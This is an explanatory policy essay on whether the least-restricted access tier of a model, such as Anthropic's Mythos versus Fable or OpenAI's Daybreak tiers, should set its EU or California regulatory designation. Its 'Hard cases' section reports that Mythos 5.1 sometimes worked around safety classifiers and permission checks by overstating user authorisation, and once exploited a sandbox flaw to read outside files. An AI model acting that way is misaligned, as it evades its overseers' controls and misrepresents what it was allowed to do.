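# Whether the least-restricted access tier should set an AI model's regulatory designation

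## Designations, safeguards and access tiers

A regulatory designation is a status that a law or regulator gives an AI model and that brings extra duties for the company behind it. Examples include the European Union's "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and California's "frontier model". Both designations treat a model as a single thing. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered versions of the same model with different restrictions, heavier for the general public and lighter for customers they had vetted. A regulator assessing how dangerous such a model is must first decide which version to assess.

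In June 2026 Anthropic released two products on the same day, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale. When a user asks it about cybersecurity, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an automated filter intercepts the request and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity filters lifted, and at launch it was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with a similar arrangement for biologists to follow. More than 95% of Fable sessions involve no handover to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable performs about as well as Mythos.

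The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is wide on the filtered subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that Fable 5 performs close to Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, while the company's launch announcement claims that Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Anthropic also says in the card that it believes Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. The company kept the arrangement for later models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, which lists cybersecurity scores only under the Mythos name.

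An official who tests Fable 5 on hacking tasks will find it about as capable as its predecessor. Mythos 5, which is available to very few people, will prove much stronger. Anthropic's own testers chose between the two case by case, using Mythos 5 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5 to learn what the public would get. A regulator whose statute allows only one designation cannot so easily rely on both.

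### Weights and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model's weights as the "mathematical parameters" that let it process inputs and generate outputs. Training adjusts these numbers, and once it ends, the developer can copy the files that store them and run the model on any suitable computer. Two products with the same weights have learned exactly the same things.

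Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving help it is capable of giving. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set for a hypothetical developer. The developer first trains the model to refuse requests that would help someone cause large-scale harm. It then adds separate AI systems called classifiers. One checks each request before the model receives it, and another reviews the request and the answer together and blocks the answer if it is harmful. Finally, the developer controls accounts by checking customers' identities, suspending and then banning those who keep making suspicious requests, and reporting the worst cases to the authorities.

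Refusal training changes the weights, so every copy of the weights includes the learned refusals. Classifiers and account controls are separate from the weights and run on the developer's servers, where the developer can switch them on or off for each customer according to what the account is allowed to do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed this as a research direction, with classifiers that would limit hacking-related capabilities to trusted researchers with authorisation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scale of identity checks, from basic registration to full know-your-customer validation, with more permissive model behaviour for users who pass stricter checks. OpenAI now makes the outcome of a request depend on both the account's approval and a setting on the request itself.

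OpenAI's figures show that the effect of removing a safeguard can depend on whether it is built into the model or into the filters around it. In August 2026 the company opened two levels of access for security professionals. One offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its "system-level cyber guardrails", according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The other offered a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to comply where Sol might still refuse. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* reports that, on OpenAI's internal test of advanced attack scenarios, Sol completed about 2% of requests with or without those guardrails, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Some of the gap may be due to skill, since GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored higher on other exploit tests. A "version" of a model can therefore mean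 the same weights with different filters, as with Fable and Mythos, or a further-trained copy with different weights.

An access tier is a group of users together with the version and safeguards they get. The public tier is open to anyone who signs up or pays, and a vetted tier is open only to people or organisations that the developer or a government has approved. (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the word differently, sorting different AI systems into tiers by purpose and capability, starting with small open models for learners.) The least-restricted tier is the one whose users meet the fewest safeguards. Anthropic planned to give biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones in place, whereas its first Mythos 5 customers got a version with the cybersecurity safeguards removed and the biology and chemistry ones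 in place. Neither version is the least restricted for every kind of danger, so a regulator would have to identify the least-restricted tier separately for each kind.

In addition to the versions in the access tiers, developers usually have a helpful-only version, trained to answer every request, which they and some evaluators use for testing. Clymer and colleagues use it as the baseline for measuring the effect of safeguards.

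Tiers of this sort depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. If it publishes them, its classifiers and account controls don't apply to copies run on other people's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious users can more easily remove the remaining safeguards from an open-weight model and that nobody can recall a release. For such a model, the public tier is in effect also the least-restricted tier, so the choice between them matters mainly for closed models.

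### What a designation does, and why lawmakers count computation

A designation sorts models into those that need special attention and those that do not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the EU duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. California's duties put more emphasis on publication. "Designation" here covers both a status that follows automatically from a numerical threshold and one that a regulator confers by decision, although EU law uses the word only for the latter.

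The number is usually training compute, the total arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training-compute threshold is an amount above which a law applies, or presumes that a model is highly capable. The EU's presumption starts at 10^25 FLOP and California's definition at 10^26. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so roughly 53,000 of these chips would take a week to reach the EU threshold. They estimate that this much computing costs about $7 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices.

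Lawmakers chose training compute for practical reasons. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. A company that uses less compute to escape the law will end up with a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Using a lot of compute is also expensive, which keeps small firms out of scope. The Commission adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that providers can calculate fairly easily.

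Compute is only loosely linked to danger, however. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with a model's prediction error in training, that error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use AI, and how well society can absorb an attack. They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter. Models above a compute threshold would then go through capability evaluations and risk assessments, and the results would determine which protective measures the developer must take.

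Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights and therefore their training compute, so a compute threshold cannot distinguish between them. The compute figure does not reflect which classifiers run or who holds an account. One of its main advantages is that a regulator can have it before the model exists, but at that stage the developer may not have decided who will get which kind of access. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests would, if anything, raise the figure slightly.

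Lawmakers could instead base designation on the number of users. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users there. They suggest pairing compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models, but a developer has no user numbers until after release.

The choice of version therefore arises after the filter. Somebody has to decide which version to test when a regulator evaluates what a model can do, or when a developer disputes its status. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that an EU provider above the compute threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. A provider in Anthropic's position would prefer to show the filtered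 version's scores.

A designation can also depend heavily on whether the statute refers to "models" or "systems". Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything around them, though they note that no common distinction exists. In their terms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two systems built on one model. The classifiers would tend to count under a law about systems but not under one about models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) deliberately defines frontier AI to include systems.

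### Two rules and a third option

Under the *public-tier rule*, a model's designation is based on the version available to the general public. The regulator would judge that version with its safeguards on, allowing for how far determined users could be expected to get round them. For Fable 5 that allowance would be small but not zero. Anthropic reports that over 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a general method of defeating the safeguards), but that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first look.

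Under the *least-restricted-tier rule*, a model's designation depends on whichever version in use has the fewest safeguards. Mythos 5 would determine the designation of the whole model, including Fable 5, even if only a tiny fraction of the model's users had access to Mythos 5.

The least-restricted-tier rule specifies which version of a model to judge but not whose use of it to consider, so it can be read in two ways. On the *as-if reading*, the regulator judges the permissive version as though everyone had access to it. On the *actual-users reading*, the regulator judges that version as used by the people who actually have access.

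Clymer and colleagues' method for estimating misuse helps to show the difference. They combine a curve, giving the chance that an attempt at serious harm succeeds for each amount of time spent on it, with a distribution of how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the curve, because getting round them uses up time. Vetting can be fitted into the same scheme as a change in who is on the distribution. Write R(v, g) for the expected harm when a group of users g has version v:

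- Public-tier rule: R(safeguarded version, general public)
- Least-restricted-tier rule, as-if reading: R(permissive version, general public)
- Least-restricted-tier rule, actual-users reading: R(permissive version, vetted users)

This extends their model, which covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and it gives no figures for security firms or government agencies. But it does show that the as-if reading concerns a situation that does not exist and that the developer may have set up its tiers to prevent. Vetting makes no difference to the designation on that reading, so a version that goes to a dozen government agencies gets the same status as one on open sale. On the actual-users reading, vetting may be almost all that matters, and the regulator has to ask whether approved users would misuse the model, lose their passwords or pass its answers on. The estimate could easily be lower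 than the one for the public tier, in which case the tier with the fewest safeguards is not the most dangerous. Anyone who favours the least-restricted-tier rule because "the capability is out there" is relying on the as-if reading, and evidence about how carefully a developer vets its customers will not sway them much.

The third option, *capability-based designation*, ignores access tiers. The regulator designates a model according to what it can do when evaluators try hard to bring out its abilities, whatever versions are on offer. Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this kind of evaluation, with further training and other enhancements to elicit a model's full capabilities. The EU's main criterion is similar. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page classifies a model by its "high impact capabilities", but it also lets the Commission act on an equivalent "impact", which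 leaves some room for considering how widely people use a model.

Capability-based designation and the as-if reading will often give the same answer, since both ignore vetting. They differ when a developer withholds the permissive version. Suppose Anthropic had released Fable 5 before offering Mythos 5 to anyone. Under the least-restricted-tier rule, the model's status would have depended on Fable 5 at first, and the later launch of Mythos 5 to a few customers could have changed it even though the weights were the same. Under capability-based designation, the status would have been the same throughout.

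How much a least-restricted-tier rule differs from capability-based designation depends on who counts as "anyone" with access. Developers and outside evaluators have helpful-only versions. If they count, the rule would judge nearly every closed model by its helpful-only version, which amounts to capability-based designation. California's statute offers a possible solution, because its definition of "deploy" excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating a model. With the same exception, a least-restricted-tier rule would base designation on the most permissive version that someone outside the laboratory has for actual work.

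## How one model is offered at several levels of access

A regulator needs a list of the versions in use to find the most permissive one that outsiders have for actual work. This list is hard to compile because developers have several technical methods for creating tiers, often combine those methods, and sometimes sell differently restricted versions under one product name.

### Four ways to make a tier

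The simplest method is to run fewer classifiers on an approved customer's requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the company's access for security professionals as having "reduced blocking classifiers". OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for its security customers distinguishes system-level measures such as classifiers, which block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals by the model itself. Changing an account setting leaves the model's own refusals in place.

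A developer can also loosen its classifiers without switching them off, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it has done. When OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two vetted levels for security work, Axios described it as Sol without system-level cyber guardrails. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that Blue customers would get the model with "system-level safeguards". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* refers to safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", and the troubleshooting guide says approved customers may still encounter some blocks. OpenAI should know its own settings, and its wording suggests that it loosened the filters rather than removing them. A regulator would have to ask for the actual settings, since journalists described the same launch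 in opposite ways.

Another method is to reroute blocked requests to a substitute model, as Anthropic does for Fable. The substitute can change from one release to the next. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 handled both kinds when Fable 5 came out, so the public's answers on restricted biology now come from a newer model, a change that did not involve Fable's own weights. A tester who scores Fable on such questions is scoring the substitute and should record which model wrote each answer. OpenAI also reroutes some requests, and its customers may see a notice that a fallback model has taken over.

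The developer can also train a more permissive variant, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol. CyberScoop reports that the training was also meant to make the model better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. To apply the least-restricted-tier rule, someone has to decide whether a further-trained copy is the same model as the original. If it is a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber could receive its own designation without changing Sol's. A developer would then have a reason to train a permissive copy rather than change the main product's filters, because doing so would protect the main product's status.

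Finally, the developer can let customers switch safeguards for each request. Requests sent through OpenAI's Responses API can include a field called "access_programs.cyber", set to Blue or Red. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the equivalent is a toggle that is off by default. A user can turn on the switch only after OpenAI has approved the organisation and one of the organisation's owners has then enabled Daybreak for a particular project or group of staff. GPT-6.1 Terra keeps its standard safeguards for any request sent through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface, even if the customer has approval for more access. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, the Blue version of Sol has its own model name.

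With a switch of this kind, an employee can move between tiers at any time. Leaving the switch off by default may prevent accidents, but anyone planning to misuse the model would turn it on, so for a designation it makes sense to count each employee who has the switch in the most permissive tier they can reach.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak's access scheme grew out of a simpler OpenAI program, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which had three levels in June 2026. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and OpenAI considered this access enough for code review, patching and threat modelling. Verified defenders got the same model with "more precise safeguards" for work such as malware analysis. The highest level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised offensive testing, including penetration testing (simulated attacks on a client's systems) and exploit development, and it came with stricter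 verification and account controls.

In August OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It has released many more models since, and they do not all follow the same pattern. At the end of November 2026 OpenAI listed access as follows:

| Models | Standard (Daybreak off or not approved) | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models; GPT-6 Luna; GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
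| GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, but reduced refusals inside a Red-approved workspace or API organisation | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers with existing approval only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
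| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Blue customers get the same GPT-6.2 Astra behavior as the public. OpenAI appears to reserve reduced refusals on its newest general models for customers who have passed the stricter Red review. Blue customers must therefore choose between a newer model that refuses more and an older one that refuses less. A regulator would have to look up the least-restricted tier for each model separately, even though both belong to the same program.

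A security analyst with Blue approval gets a more permissive version of GPT-6 Astra if their employer also has Red approval. This arrangement seems to be recent. In mid-November, OpenAI was telling Blue customers that Astra would keep its standard safeguards under Blue and that the company was working on a change. A regulator's list of tiers could therefore be out of date within a month.

Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and the customer may send requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. If the customer has also arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data, it must set up an additional safety process. This is in effect a third, unnamed vetted level, which a regulator who relied on OpenAI's tier names would miss.

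"Reduced refusals" is also an imprecise description. OpenAI uses the same phrase for GPT-5.5 under Blue and for GPT-6 Cyber under its extra approval, and it says some safeguards can remain even under Red. The table shows who can access which version, but ranking the versions would require tests.

Individuals can apply only for the Blue level, and they need an eligible paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key for signing in. Red is for approved organisations, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions for individuals. Customers at both levels must limit their use to internal security work on systems they own or have permission to test.

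### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic relies more heavily on filters around a single set of weights. In its September 2026 safety document for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the two products "configurations" of one model with identical weights and states in each section which configuration the testers used.

The testers assessed Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons risks. They concluded that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic also reports that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. That finding applies to Fable 5.1, because jailbreak tests are tests of the filters. For online influence campaigns, the testers used a helpful-only version instead of either product. It scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds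 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considers that result inconclusive, partly because the people being influenced were simulated.

Some findings about one configuration also apply to the other. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it measured how often Mythos 5 deceived users or cooperated with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable because it concerns tendencies stored in the weights. A similar inference about how much hacking help a member of the public can get would be unreliable, because that depends on the filters.

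Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos 5.1 conflict. The safety document's introduction describes it as having "certain" safeguards relaxed, but a later passage on testing methods describes it as having none. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) refers to safeguards designed for security and life-science work. Mythos 5.1 also refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it has kept its refusal training. Most likely, the testers ran Mythos 5.1 without classifiers, while customers receive it with some of them on. If so, the tested version may be more permissive than any version a customer can use, and the results would be good evidence of capability but would not describe an access tier.

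Since October "Mythos" has been even less precise as a label. Until then Anthropic had two programs for security work. Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and a separate Cyber Verification Program served other vetted professionals. Anthropic has merged them into one program with three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out in detail:

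- Defense Access covers incident investigation, malware analysis and the checking of vulnerabilities. Security teams at businesses, universities and public bodies can apply, as can individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test. Only organisations qualify. The filters still block ransomware deployment and other actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption.
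- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a hospital's security team with Defense Access and a power company with Specialized Access can both be using Mythos 5.1 under quite different restrictions. Glasswing's members have gone into the top tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes that tier as having no safeguards, which goes further than "fewest blocks" and may be a simplification.

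Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says that organisations that want the latest Mythos apply through either the Cyber Verification Program or a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, depending on their work.

### Which tier is the least restricted?

The tiers in Anthropic's cyber program have a fairly clear order, from more to less restricted. Red Team Access permits everything that Defense Access permits and more, and Specialized Access has still fewer blocks. On one benchmark, Opus 5.5 met no blocks under Red Team Access, so that test could not distinguish the two least restricted tiers. The life sciences program is harder to place in this order because biologists and security teams use Mythos with different safeguards relaxed.

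One tier is less restricted than another if its safeguards are no stronger in any area of risk and weaker in at least one. By this definition, Specialized Access is less restricted than Defense Access, and both are less restricted than Fable. The biologist's version and the security team's version cannot be ranked against each other, so the tiers are only partially ordered. Legislators who refer to "the least-restricted tier" in a law assume that every pair of tiers can be ranked.

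Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring the regulator either to choose one tier as the least restricted overall or to take the most permissive tier separately in each area of risk. The invented scores below show how the results can differ. Each score represents the expected harm if everybody had that version, which is the as-if reading of the rule.

| Tier | Cyber risk | Biology risk |
|---|---|---|
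| Public | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber program | 8 | 1 |
| Life sciences program | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the law designates any model that scores at least 9 for cyber risk or at least 5 for biology risk. A regulator who must choose one tier will probably choose the cyber program, which has the highest total score. That tier scores 8 for cyber and 1 for biology, so the model is not designated, even though biologists are using a version that scores 6 for biology. If the regulator instead takes the highest score in each area across all tiers, the model scores 8 for cyber and 6 for biology, and is designated because of its biology score.

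The area-by-area method has a weakness of its own. The pair of scores it produces, 8 and 6, describes a version that nobody has. This does no damage as long as the law tests each area against its own limit, because some real tier lies behind every score. If the law adds the scores together, the total is 14, while the highest total for any real tier is 9. In general, with R(d, t) for the risk in area d when everyone has tier t:

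- Sum over areas of the highest R(d, t) in each area ≥ highest total R(d, t) for any single tier

A law with a limit of 12 on the total would designate this model, although no tier comes near 12. Adding across areas could still be justified if the same organisation had approval under both programs, as a large research institute might, or if an attacker could combine help from two accounts. Without evidence of either, the regulator should keep the areas separate.

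It is better to read the least-restricted-tier rule area by area, because a single overall choice can miss dangerous versions. This reading also spares the regulator from deciding whether loosening a biology filter removes more or less restriction than loosening a cyber filter. However, it requires more testing, and somebody has to decide how finely to divide the areas. "Biology" may be too broad. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the public model's biology blocks by about 85% while continuing to bar risky work in virology and toxicology. A single biology score could change a lot after such a change even if help with dangerous pathogens were no easier to get. Areas defined by the harm, such as making a biological weapon, would be more stable than areas defined by school subject.

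The same example shows why regulators should measure the harmful help a user can actually obtain rather than the number of blocks. Anthropic made that cut to reduce false positives, meaning blocks on harmless requests. It later found that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards are just as robust. If it is right, Fable 5.2 is less annoying for students and programmers and no more useful to a criminal, but a count of blocks would wrongly rate it as less restricted than Fable 5.1. A regulator would want outside attempts to break the filters before accepting the company's own claim.

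### Hard cases

Several kinds of access strain the working definition, with its limits to outsiders and to actual work.

When a developer's staff use a helpful-only version to measure what a model can do, they are evaluating it, so the exception borrowed from California's statute covers them. But staff also use new models for ordinary tasks, and problems occur there too. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

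Leaving staff out of the definition is reasonable if the concern is misuse, since they are relatively few and their employer knows who they are. It is less reasonable if the concern is harm a model causes through its own actions, because a model that evades a permission check is a problem no matter who gave it the task. Counting staff as a tier would turn the rule into capability-based designation, so a lawmaker worried about internal use would do better to regulate that use directly.

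Outside evaluators are an easier case. Their access should not count as a tier, but regulators should use their findings. Anthropic gives evaluators versions with refusal training, without it, or both, and the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. This access carries some risk. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. But if evaluators' access counted as a tier, a developer could improve its legal position by refusing to let them see the unfiltered model, and regulators would lose some of their best evidence.

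The exclusion needs a boundary, because a company could describe almost any limited release as a trial. The early model in Project Glasswing was called Mythos Preview and was never on general sale, but organisations plainly used it for work. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used it to review eight production systems in twelve days, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Some of the organisations in the limited-access program reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. A practical test is whether an organisation fixes its software or changes its systems because of what the model found, or only reports on the model as an evaluator would. Customers who make such changes should count, whatever the product is called.

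On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. Agencies can use it there on data subject to the US arms-export rules known as ITAR. Agencies still apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program, so the offer differs mainly in where the model runs and who maintains the servers. Secure hosting alone does not make a version more permissive. If the same filters apply as in the ordinary program, GovCloud adds users to existing tiers without changing the least-restricted tier.

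If a developer removed further safeguards for a single intelligence agency, though, that version would count, because the agency is outside the laboratory and uses the model for work. On the as-if reading, the whole model's status could depend on a version that the regulator is not allowed to know about, and a sudden designation might reveal the arrangement. An exemption for governments would avoid this, but it would have to be narrow. "Public sector" can include city councils, health authorities and perhaps their contractors, and a version with thousands of such users is no longer a special case. It also matters which government has access. A European regulator might reasonably ignore a tier that nobody in Europe can use, at least when assessing misuse by Europeans. That argument is weaker for cyber risk, because hackers can attack from anywhere.

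Claude Security is perhaps the most awkward case, because its users never deal with the permissive model directly. The product scans a company's code, monitors it as it changes and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced scans that run on Mythos 5, and the product has since moved to Mythos 5.2. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. A legal test based on who uses Mythos would include all of those customers and give the permissive version a much larger reach, whereas a test based on what they can get from Mythos would consider a list of flaws and some proposed repairs.

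The second question is better, and the definition of an access tier can accommodate it. A product that performs one fixed task is a kind of safeguard, so Claude Security counts as a separate tier, more restricted than direct access to Mythos. Fable 5.1 allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which its predecessor seems to have restricted, so Claude Security now offers much less that the public cannot already get. Some risk remains, because a customer could submit stolen code and exploit the flaws the scan finds.

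Other products give people less direct access to a model. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October, gives open-source projects free security scans from the company's strongest models. The volunteers who maintain those projects receive only findings about their own, already public code, so they can hardly be said to have access to Mythos. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to resell their access or build it into products for others, but according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved partners can build its cyber models into security products and managed services. A consultant who runs the model and sends the client a report gives the client very little control over it. If a product instead lets the client type any request and read the raw answer, the client in practice has the permissive version, and the regulator should count that client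 as a user of it.

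## What existing laws designate

A compute threshold gives every access tier of a model the same status, whether a user runs a permissive model directly or receives a consultant's report on its findings. Access tiers can change a legal outcome only where the law depends on capability, impact, user numbers or whether a company has released the model at all, or where it governs what the company must do afterwards. All of these questions arise under the EU's AI Act. In American state law, the main question is what counts as a release.

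### How a model gets the EU status

The EU reserves systemic-risk status for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria but can only transcribe speech does not qualify. The cyber versions that OpenAI and Anthropic offer are general models with looser restrictions or some extra training, so they are not narrow in that sense.

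A general-purpose model automatically gets systemic-risk status if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also confer the status by decision, using criteria in Annex XIII. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The European Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Article 51, which contains these rules, and the Commission's *Article 52* page, on procedure, shows none either.

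A provider should estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate passes the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method, but need not describe who will use the model or with what safeguards. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep checking throughout the model's life, because later training can take the total over it.

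The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but its duties continue in the meantime and it bears the burden of proof. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with evidence such as benchmark results, training methods, expected tool use and how much text the model can process at once. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model loses the status, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. For example, a provider that succeeded partly because it expected the model to run without tools would probably have to notify again if it later gave vetted security teams a version that can use them.

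### One model, several versions

The guidelines define "model" broadly. A model begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider later develops from it, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under this approach, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are clearly one model. GPT-5.6-Cyber very probably counts as the same model as GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its changed weights, because OpenAI itself trained it from Sol. This removes most of the incentive to train a permissive copy to protect the main product's legal status. The guidelines have separate rules for outside modifiers, such as a security firm that further trains someone else's model. If the firm's changes are large enough, it can become a provider itself.

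Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the guidelines do not count the larger model's compute towards the student's total. A developer could distil its flagship into a small hacking model and argue that this student is a new model, well below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could reply that the student is a later development of the flagship, since the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. If the developer won that argument, the Commission could still designate the student by decision, provided it qualified as a general-purpose model.

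Under the guidelines, a provider may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk. The Commission will not exclude a model on the second ground because of existing or planned mitigations, such as heavy filters on the public version. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count its filters towards that work.

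Anthropic therefore could not avoid the status by pointing to Fable 5's cyber filter. It might instead argue that Fable 5's modest cyber scores show low capability, an argument the guidelines allow. The guidelines do not cover products that route some requests to a weaker model, but the argument looks weak because the scores largely reflect Opus 4.8, the model that answers those requests in Fable 5's place.

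Measures that change the weights are harder to classify. The guidelines list data curation and training techniques among the facts relevant to capability. If a developer leaves most virology out of the training data and the model never learns the subject, a low virology score is evidence of low capability. But a model trained to refuse virology questions usually still has the knowledge, and further training can make it available again. Testers could distinguish the two cases by training a copy of the model to comply and measuring how much its score rises.

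In the text the Commission approved on 18 July 2025, paragraph 23 covers a model's lifecycle and paragraph 40 covers mitigations. A stray number inside an example appears to have raised the later paragraph numbers by one, so a corrected edition may number these paragraphs 22 and 39.

### Where user numbers count

Annex XIII gives the public tier more weight. Its criteria, adopted by the EU in 2024, include a model's size, training data, compute, input and output types, and capability evaluation results. They also include reach, meaning how many people and businesses can use the model. The Annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It lists the number of registered end users separately. The European Commission also names scalability and access to tools among the criteria.

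Suppose a model has 12,000 business customers in the EU on its public tier and another 150 on a vetted tier. The public tier alone puts the model over the 10,000 threshold. If the model had only the vetted customers, it would fall far short. A reach criterion will usually depend on the public tier, because nearly all users are there.

User numbers can help a model qualify for systemic-risk status but can't exempt it. A model with high-impact capabilities gets the status under Article 51 even if it has only a dozen customers. The Commission would more naturally base a decision on reach for a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and used by half the companies in Europe, though it would still have to weigh the other criteria.

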